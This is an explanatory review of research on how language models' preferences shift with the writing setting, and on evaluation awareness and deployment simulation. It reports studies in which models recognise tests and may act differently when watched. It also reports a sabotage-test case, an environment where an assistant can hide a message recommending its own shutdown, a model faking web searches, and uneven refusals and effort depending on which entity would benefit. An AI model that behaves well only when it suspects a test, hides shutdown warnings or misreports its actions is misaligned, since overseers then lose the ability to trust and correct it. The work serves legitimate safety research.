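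They ran two controls on Llama 3.3 70B to check that wording or chance wasn't responsible. Changing the setting had made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons for this model. Rewording the two lines while keeping the setting the same made a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, did so in 8 of 150. About 8 of 150 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so temperature had no detectable effect.

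The rewording was light (one line said "composing" instead of "writing"), so it is a weak control. The stronger evidence is that the differences between settings remained after the rewording. The table shows how much Llama 3.3 70B favoured countries in the Global North on the four matters of opinion. Each figure is the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones. Zero means no favouritism, and 7.5 means that every northern country ranks above every southern one.

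| Setting | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With either wording, most of the model's northern bias disappears when it writes a vlog script.

### Why the neutral prompt is also a setting

All five models favoured northern countries more in the neutral setting, shown in the first row, than they did on average across the settings. In the experiment with 50 outcomes, the neutral rankings differed from the rest more than those of any setting except Reddit. These results count against reading the first row as the model's real opinion and the other four as distortions of it. If different kinds of writing shifted the results in different directions from a real opinion, the neutral result should lie near the middle of the others.

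In the neutral setting, where the models saw only a bare question, they also reasoned in formal, essay-like prose and hedged more than in any other setting. A model has to infer what kind of text a question comes from, and a question without context probably resembles one from an exam or a survey. Most preference studies use such prompts, so their results describe how models choose in one unusual setting.

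### Stable across categories, less so within them

The 50 outcomes fall into six categories: human life, money, animals, AI agency, the model's own preservation and world events. When Trhlik and colleagues ranked all 50, the correlation between rankings from two settings averaged 0.96, and nuclear war remained unattractive in every setting.

Averaged over the models, about 61 per cent of individual outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog setting and for none in the other three settings.

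The correlations were lower within categories. For human life, the least correlated pair of settings had a correlation of 0.71 averaged over the models, and 0.42 for Qwen3. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that settings matter most when a choice has the least objective basis.

Another explanation is that outcomes in the same category are simply closer together. The score of outcome i in setting s can be split into two parts:

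μ(i, s) = u(i) + v(i, s)

Here u is the part that stays the same in every setting and v is the part that belongs to one setting. If the v parts are unrelated to each other and to u, the correlation between two settings is

var(u) / [var(u) + var(v)]

Suppose v has a variance of 1 everywhere. Across all 50 outcomes, which range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, u might have a variance of 24, which gives a correlation of 0.96. Among outcomes that each save one life somewhere, u might have a variance of only 3, and the correlation drops to 0.75 even though the setting has the same influence in both cases. The low correlations within categories therefore show that a ranking of similar options may not stay the same when the setting changes, but they don't show that models' preferences about human life are especially unstable.

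Short lists make some of the figures look worse than they are. Mistral Small 4 had a correlation of 0.40 for outcomes about its own preservation, but there are only four such outcomes, and moving one of them two places in the ranking is enough to lower the correlation to 0.40.

### Exchange rates that more than double

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the models' exchange rates between outcomes changed across the five settings. In each setting, they fixed the score of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's score by another's. They then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the result averaged 2.47 across the five models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

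Suppose that in a news article, saving a life scores 2.0 and receiving a million dollars scores 1.0, while in a Reddit post they score 1.6 and 2.0. The ratio of the first score to the second is 2.0 in the article and 0.8 in the post, so the exchange rate has changed by a factor of 2.5.

Some of that factor comes from comparing the largest of five estimates with the smallest, which would differ even if nothing real had changed. If each estimate were typically off by 20 per cent, the largest would usually be about 1.6 times the smallest. The controls for wording and temperature covered only the country questions, so we don't know how large the factor would be for five repeats of the same setting. When Trhlik and colleagues compared settings two at a time instead of taking the extremes, the typical change was a factor of 1.55.

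The largest shifts are even less reliable. One pair in ten changed by a factor of about 22 or more, but a ratio can change greatly when the score in the denominator is close to zero, as it may be for an outcome like owing someone a dollar.

These ratios also differ from the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues, who calculated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another. Trhlik and colleagues say that the money value of a life can nearly double between settings, because its score relative to that of a large sum of money changed by a factor of 1.89. That would be correct if scores rose in proportion to the amount of money. If they rise with its logarithm, as in the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the equivalent sum would change by much more than a factor of two.

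Reasoning seems to enlarge the shifts. Qwen3's median factor was 2.33 when it could reason first and 1.36 when it had to answer at once. On the country questions, Llama 3.3 70B shifted by 2.01 places between the neutral and vlog settings with reasoning, and by 0.97 without it. But more of its comparisons were significant without reasoning (41 of 60, compared with 22), because its answers were less noisy. Counting significant results would therefore make preferences look more stable with reasoning, even though the shifts were larger.

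### Whose opinion a Reddit post expresses

A model asked to write a Reddit post may pick the country it predicts a typical Reddit user would pick. Just as a novelist can write a cruel character without becoming cruel, the model may do this without any change in its own preferences.

Trhlik and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that their prompts set a task and don't tell the model who to be. This answer is reasonably convincing for a news article, but less so for a vlog script, which the model writes in the first person for somebody else to read out. The vlog setting also produced the largest shift in the models' northern bias. They acknowledge that their study can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects.

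The question on life expectancy gives the objection some support. It asks which country's people live longer, which is a matter of fact, so a change of preference can't explain why Claude's answers differed significantly between settings in 6 of 10 comparisons. Claude may have been writing what a particular kind of author would say, or it may have made different mistakes in different kinds of text.

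The experiment still shows that the model's answers to bare questions don't reliably predict which countries it will favour in vlog scripts, whatever the reason for the difference. To learn more about the reason, a researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation which country a typical vlogger would pick. If the model's choices in vlog scripts departed from its answers to bare questions only where these predictions did too, it would probably be choosing as it expects a vlogger to. The researcher could also let the model finish the script and then ask, in the same conversation, which country it would pick for itself.

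### From a ranking to advice

A model gives advice in its own voice, so the problem of the expected author is smaller. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences measured by direct questions predict what models do for users. They used five leading models and 72 entities that people can donate to. They don't disclose what kind of entities these are, and they call the models A to E. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and asked each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

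They first measured the preferences by asking the models to choose between pairs of entities and, separately, to rank 36 entities at once. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in all five models. Then a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give the money to. The ranking from these answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the ranking from the preference questions.

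These figures are very high, but the two questions are nearly the same. The "preference" question is which entity has the most positive impact on the world. Anyone with a view on that will usually recommend the same entity to a donor, whether or not they like it. The result shows that the models judge impact consistently from one request to another, but not that liking an entity changes their advice.

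It also doesn't conflict with the results of Trhlik and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.96 between settings when they ranked all their outcomes together. Slama and colleagues chose entities that do many different kinds of work and report correlations only for the whole list, so two charities with nearly the same purpose could still swap ranks between the two questions.

Refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to refuse more often for some entities than for others. When a model declined to advise the user, the program repeated the question up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts for entities they had ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Models C, D and E also described the choice as a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals about the most preferred entities, compared with 51 to 61 per cent for the least preferred. Users who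 ask about an entity that the model ranks low are therefore less likely to get an answer, and they won't know the reason.

### From a ranking to effort

Slama and colleagues then tested whether models work harder for the entities they prefer. The simulated user asked for help with a yes-or-no question about a short passage, and promised that if the answer was correct, they would donate the prize to one of the 72 entities. The passages and questions were the same for every entity, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the entity's name or from chance.

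| Model | Correlation between preference and accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 0.15 (not significant) |
| B | 0.55 |
| C | 0.64 |
| D | −0.24 (not significant by their standard) |
| E | −0.10 (not significant) |

Model D's negative correlation did reach significance on a second set of questions. So two models did better for entities they preferred, Model D probably did slightly worse for entities it preferred, and two showed no clear pattern.

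The correlations look large because they measure how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for its least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for its most preferred. That is about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427, a difference few users would notice.

The last test is the closest to how people use agents. The models worked in a scaffold with a command line, Python and web search, on 53 research tasks from GAIA and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. The prompt said that competition organisers would donate money according to how many tasks the user's assistant solved. To limit the cost, the researchers used only each model's five most preferred and five least preferred entities, with five runs for each task and entity. They found no significant difference between the two groups of entities for any model on either benchmark.

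Slama and colleagues warn that the test may have been too weak to find a small effect, and a rough calculation supports this. Half of the runs were for preferred entities, so each group had 1,325 runs on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If agents succeed in 80 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 8 on Cybench. Detecting an effect the size of Model C's, 0.6 points, would take about 70,000 runs per group.

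Even the reading test often shows no significant effect under similar conditions. When the researchers repeated that analysis with only the ten extreme entities, the effect remained significant for Model C but not for Model B.

The agentic result does rule out large effects. Every p-value was above 0.15, which under the same assumptions excludes differences of more than about 5 points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench. A smaller drop in effort for causes the agents disliked is still possible. The experiment also varied only who would benefit from the work, so it doesn't show whether agents put less effort into the kinds of task they would rather avoid.

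### An internal direction that follows the persona

Choices and test scores can't show whether a model writing as somebody else uses the same internal process as when it chooses for itself. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* offers some evidence from a probe, which uses a model's internal activity to estimate how much it favours a task. The researchers showed the model one task at a time and recorded its activity at the end of the task's description, as a list of thousands of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the further the activity lies along it, the higher the estimate.

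They trained probes for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B to predict scores calculated from separate choices each model made between pairs of tasks in its usual assistant persona. They then changed what the models preferred. When a prompt said "you adore cheese" or the opposite, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed along with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95).

A harder test used an "evil" persona that enjoys cruelty. In Gemma, this persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have done worse than guessing. Instead, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. The probe therefore picks up something that both personas use, though its predictions account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's preferences.

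The researchers then changed Gemma's activity directly, which is known as steering. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added the direction to its activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. The assistant chose the first of these tasks between 1 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Across six other personas the range was about 5 to 95 per cent, and steering could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks.

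Steering shows that the direction can control a choice, but not that it represents liking. A direction that simply made one task stand out might have a similar effect, and the researchers say they haven't ruled out every such explanation. The steering methods they tried also failed on Qwen. When they retrained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of describing the persona in a prompt, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. In a smaller Llama model with retrained characters, the probe did carry over.

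The claims became more modest as these results came in. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, accepted in 2026 by the machine learning conference ICML, describes the preference representation as "largely shared across personas" in the abstract on the conference's website. A later version says that some preference information transfers between the personas tested with prompts, which fits the evidence better.

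The study also makes the objection about Reddit posts harder to settle. When Gemma plays the evil persona, the direction that tracked the assistant's preferences partly tracks the persona's preferences instead. At least in this model, there may be no clear internal difference between preferring something and speaking for somebody who does. A probe could still be useful in the five settings. If a model's choices changed in a Reddit post but the probe's scores didn't, the model would seem to be predicting an author's choice without taking on the author's preferences.

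### Three readings of the same evidence

These results may mean that a model has a single set of preferences and expresses them differently in different settings, as people do at work and at home. The high correlations across whole lists support this view, and so does a direction that works for several personas. In the equation for μ, the shared part u would then be the real preference, and v would be a matter of tone or tact. But it is hard to say which choices show the real preference. There is no special reason to pick those made under the neutral prompt, and the persona study found no single set of preferences that all the personas tended towards.

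Trhlik and colleagues favour the idea that a model has a family of preferences, one for each context. This fits the pattern in their results. All five models shifted towards the Global South in vlog scripts, and rewording the prompt didn't remove the effect in the one model they checked. But the number of contexts is unlimited, so if every change of choice counts as evidence of another preference, no result could count against the idea. It is useful only if preferences measured in one context predict new choices in that context better than preferences measured elsewhere do.

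The third view is that models have no preferences apart from the context. Microsoft's *Models don’t have preferences, they have context* (2026), an opinion piece by a developer advocate, gives the example of asking a model which web framework to use. The model will probably recommend React in an empty chat, since React is common in its training data, but it will recommend Svelte, another framework, in a project that already contains Svelte files. The piece concludes that the first answer was only a default and that developers should test models on realistic projects.

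The practical advice is good, but the example doesn't support the conclusion. Even a programmer who loves React would recommend Svelte for a project already written in it, because the files change which answer is useful. The stronger argument for this view is that a tendency learned from training data may not count as a preference, even if it is stable. That is partly a dispute about words. Here, a preference means a disposition to choose one thing over another, so a default that persists across many contexts counts as one.

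Trhlik and colleagues have published the models' choices, which could help test all three views. A researcher could average a model's scores over four settings and use them to predict its choices in the fifth. If there is one underlying preference, the average should predict these choices almost as well as a repeat of the fifth setting would. If there is a family of preferences, the repeat should predict them clearly better. If context alone determines the choices, another model's scores from the fifth setting should predict them better than the same model's scores from the other four. The country results already count against the last view, because in the same settings some models leaned towards the Global North and others towards the Global South.

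## From evaluation to deployment

An agent in daily use may have a year of saved notes, live tools and a conversation hundreds of messages long. Researchers usually test it with an empty memory store, simulated tools and a short prompt. The results can fail to predict what the agent does in deployment because the test is unlike the real work, or because the model detects that it is being tested and chooses differently.

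Either problem can occur without the other. An agent without notes may treat a choice between two tasks as an ordinary request, but its choice can still be a poor guide to what agents with notes would choose. A researcher could also copy real notes and tools exactly but leave in a line about grading, and the model might then pick whichever task it predicts a grader would approve of.

Memory, tools and history matter for both problems, as the table shows.

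| Shortcut in the test | How it differs from real use | How it could give the test away |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory store | No notes influence the choice | An assistant supposedly in long use has no record of it |
| Imitation tools | Errors, delays and untidy results are missing | The results are too convenient or obviously made up |
| Short history | The agent has no earlier choices to continue | The conversation opens with the one decision that matters |

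Adding invented notes to an agent's memory brings a test closer to real use, but badly written notes may make the agent more suspicious than an empty memory would, because every new user starts with an empty one.

### Three ways to measure awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, voiced or not, that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model after the session whether it was a test. The question itself introduces the idea, so a "yes" doesn't show that the model had thought of it during the session.

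Researchers can instead search the model's reasoning for mentions of tests, usually with a second model. This finds suspicions the model raises unprompted, but only if it writes them down, and some companies don't let outsiders read the reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that models without a reasoning stage mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time but don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

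The third method is to give a model finished transcripts from both tests and real use and have it classify each one. The real transcripts are needed to detect false alarms, because a model that calls everything a test would seem very good at recognizing tests if researchers showed it only tests.

### What EvalDetectBench found

Li and colleagues used the third method on 12 models, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They wrote or adapted 20 questions, such as whether the output was for a user or for evaluators to score. For each model, they chose the set of up to five questions that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's rating is the share of those questions to which the model answered "evaluation".

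A model's score is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 |
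| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 397B | 0.78 to 0.81 |

All 12 models did much better than guessing, and newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company. The trend is less clear for Anthropic, whose oldest model in the test, Haiku, is also its smallest.

Some of the score may come from simply telling chats apart from agent sessions. Only 24 per cent of the test transcripts were agent sessions, compared with 44 per cent of the real ones, so a judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60. On the other hand, the "real" transcripts include 20 prompts written to provoke harmful answers, which a model could reasonably mistake for a test. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would recognise a particular test.

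The wording of the question mattered as much here as it did in Hung's study of preferences. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from GDPval, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used for their professional jobs. When asked whether the likely motive was to complete a practical task or to measure performance, it answered "measure" at most 5 per cent of the time, but when asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, it answered "benchmark" more than 89 per cent of the time. Both answers can be right, since GDPval is a benchmark made of practical tasks, but a researcher who asked only one of the questions would report either very low or very high evaluation awareness.

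Which model wrote a transcript also affected its rating. Six models each rated how much real coding sessions by all six looked like tests. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as looking least like tests, and which model wrote a session explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in ratings. Replacing up to nine of the latest messages with ones the judge wrote hardly reduced this share.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

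*EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can detect a test when someone asks, and Li and colleagues say explicitly that they don't measure whether models act on it. The difference is easy to see in a formula. If a is the share of sessions in which the model believes it is being tested, then

observed rate = a × (rate when it believes so) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose an agent avoids a harmful task 95 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 80 per cent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 60 per cent of test sessions, the researcher will measure an avoidance rate of 89 per cent. If it suspects one in only 5 per cent of real sessions, the rate in deployment will be about 81 per cent. But if the agent avoids the task 80 per cent of the time whether or not it suspects a test, the measured rate will match the rate in deployment, even if the agent recognises every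 test.

A strange request may make the model both suspicious and likely to refuse, without the suspicion causing the refusal, so comparing sessions with and without mentions of a test can't show which case applies. To show a causal link, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the request the same. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that did this by strengthening or removing patterns of internal activity linked to awareness of being tested, which changed how safely the models behaved.

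Those experiments concern safety, and it isn't obvious how awareness would affect a choice between sorting and metaphors. The model might choose what looks most useful, or it might treat the test as an invitation to say what it likes. One could add a further switch to the crossed design, a sentence stating that the session is a test. (The opposite sentence is less useful, because few real users assure an assistant that they aren't testing it.)

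### Real coding sessions as a yardstick

Some cues come from the task and others from the environment, which includes the tools, the user's messages and the rest of the set-up. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated the two using records of real work by staff at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers had logged the requests from the staff's use of Claude Code, so they could reconstruct what the model saw and did.

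They compared three sets of sessions.

| Sessions | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff records | Ordinary | Real |
| Staff tasks run again | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Opportunity to undermine safety research | Simulated |

If the staff records and the repeated tasks give different results, the environment must be the cause. Differences between the repeated tasks and the sabotage tests come mainly from the task.

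Souly and colleagues built their simulation on Petri, an open-source program in which one language model plays the user and makes up tool results for another. They found that the invented tools could be suspiciously convenient and the results obviously fake, so they copied Claude Code's tools, pattern of requests and way of managing a long conversation to make the simulation more realistic.

The realistic scaffold largely kept the models from recognising tests. When three Claude models were shown a staff record and a repeated task side by side and asked which was the test, two did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. But all three could still identify the sabotage tests, often reasoning that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes.

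Two features of the comparison may have made the ordinary tasks harder to tell apart. First, the staff work at an institute that tests AI systems, so some of their real sessions may look like tests. Second, Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the staff records, while each model judged simulated sessions of its own. Given what Li and colleagues found about authorship, the result for Sonnet 4.5 is the cleanest, because only that model wrote both sets of sessions it compared.

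Souly and colleagues also searched for unprompted mentions that the task might be a test. With reasoning on, these appeared in 36.3 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1 per cent for the Opus preview. With reasoning off, the figures were 26.5 and 12.7 per cent. A scratchpad may make a model more likely to identify a task as a possible test, or it may only provide more text in which such mentions can appear. The researchers found no mentions from GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning.

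They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. As they acknowledge, this is only partly reassuring, because a model could behave well because it recognises the sabotage tests.

The same problem affects preference tests. Even with realistic notes and tools, "Which of these two tasks would you prefer?" is an unusual question to ask a coding agent. It would be less conspicuous to give the agent a to-do list containing both tasks, leave the order open and record which one it starts first.

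### Twelve features of the environment

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured which features of a test change a model's behaviour and which make it suspicious, using the same environments for both. They mainly studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions the humans involved would disapprove of, rather than preference rankings. In one of their 11 environments, an assistant sorts a chief executive's messages and can hide one that recommends shutting the assistant down.

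They varied 12 features. Six were strategic, meaning that they affect whether breaking the rules would serve some goal of the agent's:

- whether the system prompt gives the agent a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the agent faces replacement or some other threat
- whether a person will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether anyone can read its reasoning

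The other six were instructions against misbehaviour, instructions about independence, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the scratchpad.

The program chose the value of each feature at random and independently, which allows the researchers to separate the effects as in a crossed design. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted this formula:

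P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁ − c₂ − … − c₁₂))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one feature's current value. The researchers estimated the contributions by Bayesian updating, which starts from a vague guess and narrows it as data come in. They reported the effects as odds ratios, so a feature with an effect of 2:1 doubles the odds of misbehaviour, which would raise a rate of 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

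Strategic and other features explained the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the agent a goal, putting that goal in conflict with the humans' wishes, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Whether the action was likely to work made little difference, but the cues about this were often subtle and the models may have missed them, so it is only some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences.

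The newest Claude models reacted most strongly to goal conflict, but the reason may be harmless. Much of the effect came from an environment in which a user asks the agent to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When goals conflicted, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which was counted as unsanctioned behavior.

The researchers' first environments produced almost no misbehaviour, so they modified them until it appeared. Even then it was unevenly spread. GPT-5 misbehaved in 678 of its 7,557 samples, all in one environment, where the researchers say confusion about the task may explain some cases. The findings are therefore better evidence of which features matter in such environments than of how often agents misbehave at work.

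To study awareness of being tested, Järviniemi and colleagues analysed only the three Claude 4.5 models, which mentioned tests most often and whose reasoning they could read. Conflicts and threats at most doubled the odds of a mention, even though the text often discussed them at length. Human review and the chance of success had about as large an effect, which surprised the researchers because these features had hardly changed behaviour. If suspicion of a test were the main cause of the models' behaviour, one would expect the same features to have the largest effects on both behaviour and mentions of tests. The mismatch suggests that suspicion isn't the main cause, at least in these environments, but models don't always mention what they have recognised.

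In these tests, adding irrelevant material, as a full memory store would, changed awareness only modestly and in only two of the three models. The added material raised unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and lowered it in Meta's. Naming the scratchpad SCRATCHPAD_REASONING, a label that appears in well-known alignment tests, had a small effect in the most capable group of models. Researchers who add a scratchpad to a preference test would do better to choose a different name.

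### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can start from real conversations instead of making an artificial test more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after identifying details were removed. It measured 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as inventing tool results, but did not measure preferences.

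The program picks a random user message from conversations with the current model and deletes everything after it. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply. A grader then checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that show it is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave that way after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks real conversations with it, so the researchers can see how accurate the forecast was.

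Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the changes of this size where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual test 54 per cent.

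For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and real rates of misbehaviour, but reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gives 0.87. Both correlations are high because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and stay more common from one model to the next. In the preregistered test, the simulation didn't beat reusing the previous model's rates overall. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, where a forecast is most useful.

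The worst error was in predicting how often a model uses the web browser as a calculator and then behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

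They also compared awareness in simulated conversations, real conversations and ordinary tests, using GPT-5.2 throughout. The table gives the share of transcripts each measure flagged.

| Measure | Real use | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning states that this is a test of alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
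| The reasoning discusses how someone will check the work | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

All three rates in the simulated conversations were within 2.6 times the rates in real use. Many of the ordinary tests were easy to recognize as tests from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

This comparison was the easiest case for the method because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and Li and colleagues found that traces of the older model remain. But the forecast for GPT-5.4, which continued GPT-5.2's conversations, was also close. The forecast was 2.7 mentions of a test per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 2.2.

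The ChatGPT results cover only part of real use. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also simulated one reply at a time. Agents are harder to simulate because they may call tools hundreds of times. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

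Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared each real session with its simulation and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The researchers had tuned the imitation against this judge, so a more capable model might still notice differences.

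Researchers could also use the method to study preferences. They could take real sessions in which an agent had a choice of what to do next, restore the memory store as it was at that moment, and run the next step with and without the notes. This comparison would understate the effect of the notes, because notes that shaped the earlier conversation would still influence the agent through it after being removed.

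Researchers outside the large companies rarely have such records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but WildChat contains chats, not agent sessions.

### Values in 309,815 conversations

Researchers can also study what models have already said to real users, without running any test. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) extracted 3,307 values from hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They count a consideration about what is good or right, such as "factual accuracy", as a value if it appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. They judge this from the answers and make no claim about what inside the model produced them.

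Anthropic extended this work in *How Claude's values vary by model and language* (2026). Its researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and used a program to look for them in 309,815 conversations where users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. To summarise the results, the researchers looked for groups of values that tend to replace each other. On one resulting scale, for example, more warmth usually goes with less rigour.

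The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes four such scales. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas, while Opus 4.7 more often questioned their assumptions and warned of risks. Claude was warmest in Hindi and more rigorous in English and Russian, so two people who show it the same business plan in different languages may get noticeably different feedback.

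These are averages adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The four scales together capture only about 15 per cent of the remaining variation, so one can infer little about any single conversation from the model and the language.

Another weakness is that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models under study. It may treat its own style as the baseline and label warmth or caution mainly where other models differ from it. It may also label the same degree of politeness differently in Hindi and in Russian. Anthropic reviewed some labels by hand and checked for differences between languages with 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translation check can't reveal a bias towards one model's style that is the same in every language. Labelling a sample with another company's model would be a better test for such a bias. The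 Decoder also points out that the results largely match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, which is not independent confirmation.

### What observation can and cannot show

Records of real use show what agents do with the notes, tools and histories that people give them. Researchers don't have to build a convincing test, and large samples can reveal behaviour they didn't think to look for. These records may be enough for a company that only wants to know how often its agent flatters users.

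Preferences are harder to observe in deployment because users normally decide what the agent does. If someone asks for a sorted list and gets one, the record doesn't show whether the model would have preferred a different task, such as writing metaphors. Likewise, a warm answer to a nervous user may reflect what the model thinks that user needs rather than a preference for warmth. Anthropic says it describes patterns in Claude's answers and doesn't attribute values to Claude as an agent.

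Comparing users who have memory switched on with users who don't is also misleading, because the two groups may do different work. Suppose an agent starts with the sorting job in 70 per cent of sessions with office workers and 20 per cent of sessions with novelists, whether or not it has notes. If office workers account for 80 per cent of the sessions with notes but only 40 per cent of those without, the agent will start with sorting 60 per cent of the time with notes and 40 per cent without, so the notes will appear to add 20 percentage points even though they have no effect.

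A company could avoid this by switching saved notes off at random in some sessions, with the users' permission, and recording the choices agents already make for themselves. These include which item on a list they start with, which of two equally good tools they call and, for the Claude models that have the option, when they end a conversation.
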